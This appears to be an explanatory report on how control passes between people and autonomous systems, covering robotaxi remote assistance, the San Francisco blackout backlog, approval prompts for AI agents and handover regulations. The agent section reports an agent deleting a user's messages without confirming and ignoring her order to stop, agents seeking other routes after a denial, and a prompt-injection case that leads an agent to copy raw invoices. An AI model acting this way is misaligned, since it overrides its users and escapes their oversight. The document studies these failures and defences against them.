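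In remote assistance, a person gives the machine information or advice, but the machine keeps control. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, allows only remote assistance. Its staff might suggest a way round an unusual road closure, but the lorry follows the suggestion only if it can do so safely. Tesla allows both, but permits remote driving only at up to 10 mph and when everything else has failed.

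Remote assistance, unlike remote driving, does not involve a takeover, but bad advice can still cause a bad manoeuvre. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven American companies, describes a Waymo robotaxi that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven had said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and assistant are safe together.

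The distinction between advising a car and driving it also matters less when the team is busy, because a car that won't move without an answer has to wait in either case.

### How many machines can one person serve?

In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of machines one person can serve. It depends on the interaction time, which is how long the person spends on each request, and the neglect time, which is how long a machine then works acceptably without help:

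fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a car drives for 120 minutes between requests and each request takes 2 minutes, the fan-out is 120 / 2 + 1 = 61. This is an upper limit because it assumes that each request arrives just as the previous one ends. Real requests overlap, so some cars have to wait.

Suppose one operator serves 40 such cars. They make 20 requests an hour, and the operator can answer 30, so the operator is busy 67% of the time. The standard single-server queueing model gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

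mean wait = share of time busy / (answers per hour − requests per hour) = 0.67 / (30 − 20) hours = 4 minutes

The model assumes that requests arrive independently, at random times and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that most answers are short and a few are long, that the operator takes requests in order, and that no car withdraws its request. It ignores that a waiting car can't make another request. Allowing for that lowers the wait to about 3 minutes. With 61 cars, the full fan-out, the wait would be about 12 minutes.

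Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask for help after every 10 minutes of driving. The queue grows until only about five cars are driving. Together, those five make one request every two minutes, which is all the operator can answer. The other 35 are waiting or being served. In each cycle, a car spends 10 minutes driving, 68 minutes waiting and 2 minutes getting help. The fan-out drops from 61 to 6. This assumes that all 40 cars stay in service and that the operator never slows down.

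Sharing operators between more cars shortens waits on an ordinary day. If four operators share 160 cars, there is still one operator for every 40 cars, but the average wait in the standard model falls from 4 minutes to about 34 seconds, because one operator is often free when another is busy. If the power cut affects all 160 cars, however, about 140 of them get stuck, the same proportion as before. Sharing helps when requests coincide by chance, but not when a common cause affects all the cars at once. It would still help if the power failed in only one of several cities.

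### Workload and the operator's speed

People also slow down when they are overloaded. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviews research on people who supervise swarms, which are groups of simple robots whose local interactions produce complex behaviour. Performance gets worse when the workload is very high or very low. Interruptions increase errors, and people can take a long time to recover their awareness of the main task. Frequent task switching is associated with slower responses and more errors.

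One model in the review, by Birsen Donmez and colleagues, represents the operator as a server whose speed depends on workload. If overload during the power cut lengthened each answer from 2 minutes to 3, about 37 of the 40 cars would be stuck instead of 35.

In a 2009 experiment, Michael Lewis, Paul Scerri and others had people search a simulated disaster site with 4, 8 or 12 robots. The participants chose the robots' paths and controlled their cameras. Performance improved from 4 robots to 8 and got worse at 12, while workload kept rising. Because the participants had to direct every robot, the result doesn't set a limit for robotaxis, which need human help only occasionally.

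Giving the machines more autonomy reduces the operator's workload. Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment by Andreas Kolling and colleagues in which even simple autonomous swarms did better at simulated foraging than swarms in which a person controlled low-level actions. But people adapted better to unstructured environments. A fleet that needs people mainly for surprises will tend to need many people at once, because one surprise can affect the whole fleet.

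### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

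Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to its California regulator.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | First dark signals detected, and the cars cope |
| About 3:00 PM | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 PM | Requests rise well above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up parking and recalling cars |

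Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, cars would have made more than three-quarters of the crossings without a long stop. The procedure usually worked, but enough cars still stopped to obstruct traffic in the city.

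City officials described the effects at a hearing in March 2026. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. The authority also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

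Emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city's emergency department called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The power cut had therefore overloaded both the queue of cars asking for advice and the queue of people trying to get cars moved.

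Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo could have suspended the service sooner. But its engineers had also designed the cars to wait for an answer at an intersection, so better management would have fixed only part of the problem.

Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager said cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also told the hearing that it had created a triage system and increased training for its hotline staff.

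The changes address the cause of this backlog, but the next one may have a different cause. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in holiday gridlock (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*), and a map of blacked-out areas would not have helped.

### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how they staff remote assistance and how fast it works. None disclosed how often its vehicles send requests for help. The table combines the companies' replies with his office's report. The delays shown are one-way and cover only the time data takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistance centre.

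| Company | Staffing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 agents on duty at four centres | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from the Philippines |
| May Mobility | A "relatively small number" at one centre | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | One centre, number of staff not given | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | US centres, number of staff not given | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Several centres, number of staff not given | 333 ms at worst |
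| Tesla | Two centres, number of staff not given | Not given |
| Aurora | Two centres, number of staff not given | Not given |

The differences in delay would be a serious risk in remote driving, but the report also treats them as one in remote assistance, where they matter less. A two-minute stop is 480 times as long as Waymo's delay of 250 milliseconds. A better test of remote assistance would be how long the slowest 1% of requests take to be answered on the busiest day. In its letter, Waymo says only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

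Waymo had just over 3,000 vehicles at the time, or about 43 for each agent on duty. That is close to the 40 in the invented example, but the comparison is loose because some of the vehicles would have been parked and some agents handle only certain kinds of request. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person answers. But at dark signals, cars that had asked for confirmation waited for it, so the same staff faced a very different workload.

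### Why a sound rule can fail in a fleet

Stopping to ask for help when unsure is a sensible rule for one car if somebody answers promptly, but when a fleet shares one operator, each car that stops to ask makes the others wait longer.

Suppose a human check at a dark signal avoids 10 units of harm, and a car that blocks an intersection does 1 unit of harm per minute. Under the standard model with 40 cars, a car on an ordinary day is stopped for 6 minutes, including the time the operator takes to answer, so it does 6 units of harm to avoid 10. In the power cut, it is stopped for 70 minutes and does 70 units of harm to avoid the same 10. The harm from switching has grown because the other cars are following the same rule, not because the car or the operator has become worse at the task.

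The rule can also lead to more requests, because stopped cars cause congestion, which puts other cars in more unusual situations. Engineers who test one car at a time would miss this, because a single car never has to queue.

A car could instead request the expected wait from the operations centre before deciding whether to stop. This extends the rule from *When is a switch worth its cost, and who should start it?*, under which a machine should stop waiting sooner if a reply is less likely. The harm from waiting should include the delay to everyone behind the car.

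### Comparing the remedies

The invented power cut shows how differently four remedies work. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as before.

| Remedy | Effect with 40 cars | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One reserve operator | 30 cars stuck instead of 35 | Keeping up would take at least seven operators |
| Priority by consequence | The three most harmful stops end within about 8 minutes | Just as many cars are stuck |
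| Cars ask a tenth as often | Two or three cars stuck | Nine in ten of the former checks no longer happen |
| Cars pull over to wait | 35 cars stuck, but out of the way | There may be nowhere to pull over |

Reserve staff help most with small surges. Missy Cummings has called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But each extra operator in the example frees only about five cars. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and can add staff or make fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet may work faster, provided the cars can reach somewhere to park.

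To prioritise stopped cars by consequence, operators need to know which one is doing the most harm. A car may not detect that it is holding up an ambulance three vehicles back. In San Francisco, the people best placed to know were on hold, so emergency services need a way to move a car to the front of the queue. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so the order in which operators free them matters. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car independently.

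In the example, reducing the number of requests has by far the largest effect. But it also means fewer human checks, which is worthwhile only if the lost checks rarely prevented an accident. Outsiders can't judge that, because none of the companies has disclosed how often human advice changes a vehicle's plan. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Its software has probably improved at avoiding these obstacles, but the percentages don't show how far the total number of interactions has fallen.

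A minimal risk condition, the safe state a machine reaches when nobody takes over, limits the harm if the other remedies fail. Aurora says its lorries would pull safely off the motorway if nobody answered. A car at a city intersection has fewer places to stop, so it should look for one before it enters the intersection. A hundred cars stopped in their lanes can close a district to fire engines, although one stopped car may be acceptable.

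Pulling over also works without a data link. Koopman argues that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. If an earthquake also took down the mobile network, neither reserve staff nor a priority list could help, and each car would have to get off the road on its own.

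## How does control pass between people and AI software agents?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Suppose a company asks one to reconcile its supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. If the agent stops halfway to ask a question, the files stay where they are, and someone can answer a few hours later.

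Time pressure is therefore usually much lower than in a car, but a missed hand-over can still be harmful. An agent may work unwatched for an hour and build every later step on an early mistake. Some actions are also irreversible, such as sending the auditor the raw invoices. Stopping can be risky too, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both the old and new copies unusable.

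### Four points of transfer

| Point | Who starts it | What the person does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Agent or permission system | Allows or denies one step | Clicks "allow" without reading |
| Question | Agent | Makes a choice or supplies information | The agent carries on when it should ask |
| Interruption | Person | Stops or redirects the work | Notices the problem too late |
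| Review at the end | Person or company procedure | Accepts, corrects or rejects the result | Cannot follow how the agent got there |

When an agent asks for approval or an answer, the person makes that one decision and the agent keeps control of the rest of the task. The person may take over the whole task after an interruption or a final review.

An interruption works only if something enforces it. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, whereas a permission system outside the agent can block an action until the person answers.

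### How much the person can change

People use "human in the loop" for all four points, so the phrase gives little indication of how much influence the person has. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements using the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause and get an answer from an outside source, here a person. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The option to stop the program doesn't count.

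| Arrangement | Mathematical equivalent | Real queries | Example: planning a car route | Failures to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Total function | None | Accept or reject one route | Fatigue, too much trust, reluctance to stop the machine |
| Endpoint action | Many-one reduction | One, at the end | Choose from several routes | Unclear output, poor interface, too little time |
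| Involved interaction | Turing reduction | More than one, often with no fixed limit | Settle the timing, type of route and stops together | Unclear roles, fatigue, biases that add up |

A person answering an agent's approval prompt can only allow or deny the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another path after a denial. The prompt is therefore a real query, although it looks like trivial monitoring, because a denial changes how the agent does the work instead of ending it. Someone who stops an agent from deleting a folder may next have to decide whether it can empty the folder.

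Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They developed these categories from earlier research and consultations with startups, so the last column of the table gives reasoned expectations rather than counts of failures. The arrangements can be hard to tell apart. Chiodo and colleagues class Uber's test car in Tempe as trivial monitoring, but its operator could steer as well as stop, which seems closer to an endpoint action.

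The argument for involved interaction is that each question a person answers gives them influence and reveals something about what the machine is doing. But this interaction also makes responsibility harder to assign. If a person has answered 20 questions and the result is wrong, it may be impossible to tell which answer caused the error. The argument also assumes that the person thinks about each question, and Chiodo and colleagues warn that many small interactions can hide superficial engagement.

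### What the companies have measured

Two AI companies have published self-reported figures on how people supervise agents. The first four rows come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent Claude Code and other software that uses its models. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers its own research staff.

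| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Claude Code sessions that run without any manual approval | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Interruptions | Turns in which the user stops Claude Code | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Human involvement | Tool calls by customers' agents in which a person appears to take part | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |
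| Irreversible actions | Tool calls by customers' agents that appear impossible to undo | 0.8% |
| Interventions | Successful OpenAI tasks, of 4 to 8 hours each, with at least one human intervention | Over half in the last six months |

A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

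Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that explanation, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who approve each step can deny an action instead of interrupting. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many errors users missed.

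Even a 0.8% rate of irreversible actions can add up over a long run. If each action had that chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, a run of 200 actions would have an 80% chance of including at least one. Most of these would be harmless, such as a correct email to a customer, but a person who checks only at the end would be too late to prevent any harmful ones.

Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the model tended to overestimate human involvement. The data on customers' agents also consist of separate tool calls, so they can't show whether a series of individually harmless steps was harmful as a whole.

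OpenAI likewise used an AI classifier and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The 4 to 8 hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed because nobody stepped in. It also doesn't show whether people stepped in to fix the work or because they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

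By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. If many of the longer tasks need a person at some point, agents will compete for human attention, much as the robotaxis did in the power cut.

### Reviewing the finished work

Software companies have long had a final hand-over of this kind. A developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI.

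The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers came to cover 84% of pull requests.

If those shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

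The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. The company had many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may get different results.

Part of the decline may come from volume alone. After accounting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often in open-source AI projects, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

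Reviewers also have less help regaining awareness of the work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked, 49% said they more often encountered code authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. If the author hasn't followed the agent's work either, the reviewer has nobody to ask.

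Most respondents thought that using AI to review code had made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers were more likely to turn to it. Newman and colleagues measured opinions at one company, so they can't tell whether using AI added to the difficulty or the difficulty led people to use AI.

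### Do frequent approvals keep their value?

Many agents ask for approval before they act, because reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is too late. Claude Code used to ask by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. If nearly all the requests are harmless, people may stop reading them, just as drivers stop watching a car that rarely fails.

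An Anthropic test suggests that people stop checking. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes the company's account of the test, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their normal requests. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says that auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action, would have blocked 89%.

These figures come from the company that makes the product. The 89% is hard to judge without knowing how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Paid testers may also have been less careful than people working on their own files. The test had no group that received fewer requests, so it can't show that the frequency of requests caused the poor result.

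Yan's experiment is more informative about frequency. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry spent a simulated day with an agent that took 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved each action themselves. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and passed the rest on to the user. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

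| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| AI model screens first | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets rules first | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who got fewer requests were no more careful with them. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anybody, so the result doesn't rule out fatigue. Yan also recruited some of the third group separately, and no real money or data was at stake. Still, the experiment shows that cutting the number of requests is not enough by itself.

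The content of the request also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks like the invoice example. The agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, using one of four displays.

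| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero.

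More informative approval requests take about twice as long to read as the short description. At 100 requests a day, that is 55 minutes of reading instead of 27. Informative requests are therefore practical only if they are rare, and even rare requests must be informative to be useful.

Users who face too many approval requests often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do to the files. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar requests. Software that treats past approvals as a sign of trust may therefore be relying on approvals that users gave out of fatigue.

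A company can check whether human review of an agent's proposals is still effective. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends planting faulty proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy specifies.

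### Can an agent tell when it should ask?

Agents would make fewer requests if they asked only when unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This suggests it has some ability to recognise uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To check whether it asks at the right moments, researchers would also have to count the mistakes it made without asking.

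Almost half of the times Claude stopped itself, it did so to find out what the user wanted. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops and asked the user to clarify a vague request in 13%. It sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. An agent that is good at noticing unclear requests can still be confident about a harmful action.

Yan tested a rule under which an AI model passes a case to the user when its confidence is low. The model read descriptions of software tools and sorted them by what they could do, such as deleting or spending, so that a user could ban a whole category. On its own, it missed 14% of the tools that a ban should have stopped. Passing low-confidence cases to the user cut this to 11% but raised needless requests from 4% to 7%. Most of the mistakes remained because the model had been confident about them.

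A separate model may be better placed than the one carrying out the task to decide when to ask the user. In Yan's experiment with the simulated day, the screening model referred all seven excessive actions to users, but only three of the 11 legitimate ones. It judged just 18 actions, so this is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. Users still approved 46% of the excessive actions.

An agent's uncertainty is least useful when somebody is trying to mislead it. In the invoice example, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw data, and it may do so without showing any uncertainty.

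### Asking before actions that can't be undone

A rule based on reversibility lets the agent act if somebody can easily undo the result, and requires approval if nobody can. The rule doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. It is a form of the expected-cost comparison used for other switches.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's actions are wrong and that each approval takes 20 seconds. If undoing a mistake takes two minutes, approval saves at most 6 seconds per action on average, which is less time than it takes, so the agent should act without asking. If undoing a mistake takes ten hours, approval could save up to 30 minutes per action on average. Even a reviewer who catches one mistake in eight would save almost four minutes per action, so the agent should ask.

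*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The system blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, and its classifier becomes hard to maintain if they are too fine.

It isn't always clear from a command whether its effects can be undone. A request to run a setup script may look routine even if the script deletes files. An action can also become irreversible later, for example if a backup expires before anybody notices the mistake. Some actions, such as reading private messages, can't be undone even though they leave the computer unchanged.

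The rule also has to account for earlier steps. Copying the raw invoices into report.csv is easy to reverse, and sending a file to the auditor is normally permitted, so the system can recognise the problem only if it knows that the file contains the raw invoices. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent used to make each new one, without relying on the agent's own account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe outcomes fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, which also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

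The monitor has a separate verdict for actions with missing evidence, and the version that Hossain and colleagues tested also blocked these actions. This is a better use of uncertainty than relying on the agent's own confidence, because the verdict depends on what the record contains.

Designers can also make more actions reversible. An agent can work on a copy of the files, or in a sandbox, a closed area of the computer that limits what the agent can affect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's self-reported figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests for permission by 84%. The protection depends on someone setting up the sandbox correctly.

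These studies don't compare uncertainty and reversibility on the same tasks, but together they favour checking first whether an action can be undone. The invoice agent could edit copies freely and ask a question if the totals were ambiguous. It would need approval to send the file, however confident it was, and the approval request would have to show that the file came from the raw invoices.

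## What guidelines exist for safe switching, and what supports them?

United Nations rules specify how a car that drives itself on motorways must ask the driver to take over, and what it must do if the driver ignores the request. Most other autonomous machines have no rules this detailed. Designers of cockpit assistants and remotely operated robots rely mainly on guides that describe a good handover but rarely give numerical criteria for one.

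### The guides and the laws

Mica Endsley's 2017 paper *From Here to Autonomy* draws design recommendations from decades of research. She describes an "automation conundrum" in which the people overseeing automation become less aware of the situation and less able to take over as the automation becomes more capable and reliable. Her recommendations include automating only where necessary, keeping the operator in the loop and limiting the number of modes.

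*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) gives general requirements for automated systems, drawn from published research. Most of the team worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Engineers adapt the requirements to their own system by interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role.

SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) comes from a European aviation project and is meant for designers with little training in human factors. The designers break the existing job into small tasks, redesign who does what, and then look for risks in the new arrangement. The project calls its design principles "suggestions not truths".

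These guides draw on other people's experiments, many of which tested something narrower than a complete hand-over. SafeTeam also refined its method alongside two design projects, which reasonably tests whether designers can use the method, but not whether it makes hand-overs safer.

UN Regulation No. 157, which sets the rules for the motorway car, has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The details here come from the 2023 text. Some may have changed, because a Council of the European Union document listed the regulation among those up for modification in June 2026.

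The UN rules for fully driverless systems mentioned earlier are a separate regulation, number 185. UNECE adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 157 entered into force seven months after adoption, and a similar interval would bring Regulation 185 into force in early 2027.

The new regulation relies less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An authority can easily check whether a car waits ten seconds, but ten seconds may be wrong for that car. A manufacturer can use a safety case to justify a better figure, provided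 the assessor can spot a weak argument.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it in a safe state. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cars come under separate vehicle law, so Article 14 will affect the motorway car only if the European Commission adds the article's requirements to that law.

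The guidelines and laws set six main requirements for a handover: clarity about who is in control, early warning, a confirmed transfer, a ready human, a safe state if nobody responds, and a tested recovery.

### Showing who has control

McDermott and colleagues require automation to notify the person when its level changes, because the responsibilities of both may change too. The United Nations rules are more specific. While a car is driving itself on a motorway, it must show a steady light that the driver can notice from the corner of their eye. When the car requests a takeover, the light must change, for instance by blinking or changing colour. The system is also off by default at the start of every trip, so a driver never starts in a mode left on from the previous trip.

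The accident record strongly supports the general requirement. The crew of the USS John S. McCain lost track of which station controlled the steering, although the equipment worked throughout. The evidence for this particular light is weaker, because a driver can see it without remembering what it means for the steering.

### Warning early enough

McDermott and colleagues ask for a warning "with enough time to allow the operator to intervene effectively". The UN regulation similarly requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but it also sets the usual wait before the car begins to stop at 10 seconds.

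A driver who doesn't take over within the 10 seconds can still do so while the car brakes, which takes another nine seconds from 130 km/h at 4 m/s². With the illustrative takeover times used earlier, about one driver in 11 would not have taken over by the time braking begins, and about one in 120 by the time the car reaches a standstill. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin to stop immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds.

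Experiments clearly support giving drivers more time and adding sound or vibration to the takeover request. Their results differ on the best warning time, so the 10-second warning is a convention with some supporting evidence.

Timing also depends on what the person is doing. McDermott and colleagues give the example of an assistant that delays routine sensor news for two minutes while its operator finishes a life-critical procedure, but interrupts at once if the operator misses a critical step. The motorway car can't delay a takeover request until the film ends, but it could tell the driver about the roadworks during a quiet stretch several kilometres earlier.

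### Confirming the transfer

The motorway car confirms a requested takeover by checking the driver's hands and attention. The driver can also switch the system off with a button, but the car has to check that they are holding the wheel. The button's design must prevent accidental use, for instance by requiring a long or double press.

SafeTeam recommends that people and software share their status and intentions, so that each can detect when the other is failing. In its cockpit example, one pilot announces the plan to the other, and standard terminology reduces the risk of misunderstanding.

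The McCain collision gives moderate support for requiring both sides to confirm a transfer of control. There is weaker evidence that a camera can confirm readiness. In the Philadelphia crash, a similar check would have classified looking at a phone as looking at the road.

### Keeping the person ready

A car driving itself on a motorway must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds. This test detects drivers who are asleep or absent, but not those who have lost track of the traffic, so a driver engrossed in a film can easily pass it.

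McDermott and colleagues advise designers to keep operators involved through "meaningful and relevant tasks", however much the machine does. SafeTeam recommends avoiding workloads high enough to tire people or low enough to make them lose focus.

There is strong evidence that people who are out of the loop take over more slowly and less well. There is much less evidence on how much involvement prevents this. The ten minutes of manual work that improved monitoring in a flight simulator is a useful starting point, but it may not be the right amount for a motorway.

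### Reaching a safe state alone

McDermott and colleagues require automation to "maintain its own safety" if the operator is absent. For the motorway car, this means stopping with the hazard lights on. If the car has to change lanes first, it normally can't start to do so in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre. Once it has stopped, the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

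A car that detects the closed lane at the last moment has to brake harder than it would after an unanswered request, whatever the driver is doing. The required detection range of 150 metres at 130 km/h assumes braking at 5 m/s², which stops the car in about 130 metres. At the 4 m/s² used for an unanswered request, the car would need 163 metres and hit the roadworks.

This is the easiest of the six demands to test, because the stop doesn't depend on how a person reacts. Approval tests include stopping for a blocked lane and for several obstacles in a row. A track test gives less assurance about where to stop on a real road, where the hard shoulder may also be closed.

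### Recovering after the transfer

A hand-over also needs a plan for what happens afterwards. McDermott and colleagues want systems to degrade gracefully, so that people have time to recover. If a remote operator's radio link is about to fail, for example, the system could warn the operator, estimate the vehicle's position during the outage and predict when the link will return. The system shouldn't reboot when the link returns.

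SafeTeam includes useful questions for designers about what would happen if an action failed and whether the system could recover and resume, but it doesn't set a standard for the answers. The UN rules also don't set a time limit for the driver to be steering steadily. Drivers in one simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to reach that point, so a car could meet every requirement for the takeover request and still leave the driver weaving through roadworks.

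Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs takeover requests and their causes, overrides, suppressed driver inputs and stops, including on trips that end safely. Researchers could use these logs to count the successful hand-overs that accident reports leave out.

However, the logs record the time only to the nearest second or so, which is coarse for a takeover that lasts two or three seconds. They have separate entries for a driver who presses the button, steers, brakes or accelerates, but not for one who just takes hold of the wheel when asked. The logs also aren't required to record how well the driver steers afterwards.

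### Where the guidance conflicts

Keeping the driver involved gives up some of the relief that automation is meant to provide. On a four-hour trip, driving manually for ten minutes every hour would take 40 minutes of the driver's free time and add four takeovers.

The UN rules allow the driver to watch a film on the car's display, while McDermott and colleagues ask for meaningful tasks throughout. Both can be reasonable, depending on what happens if the driver doesn't respond. Drivers can relax if the car can always stop safely by itself, but letting them watch a film would be reckless if they must correct the car within two seconds.

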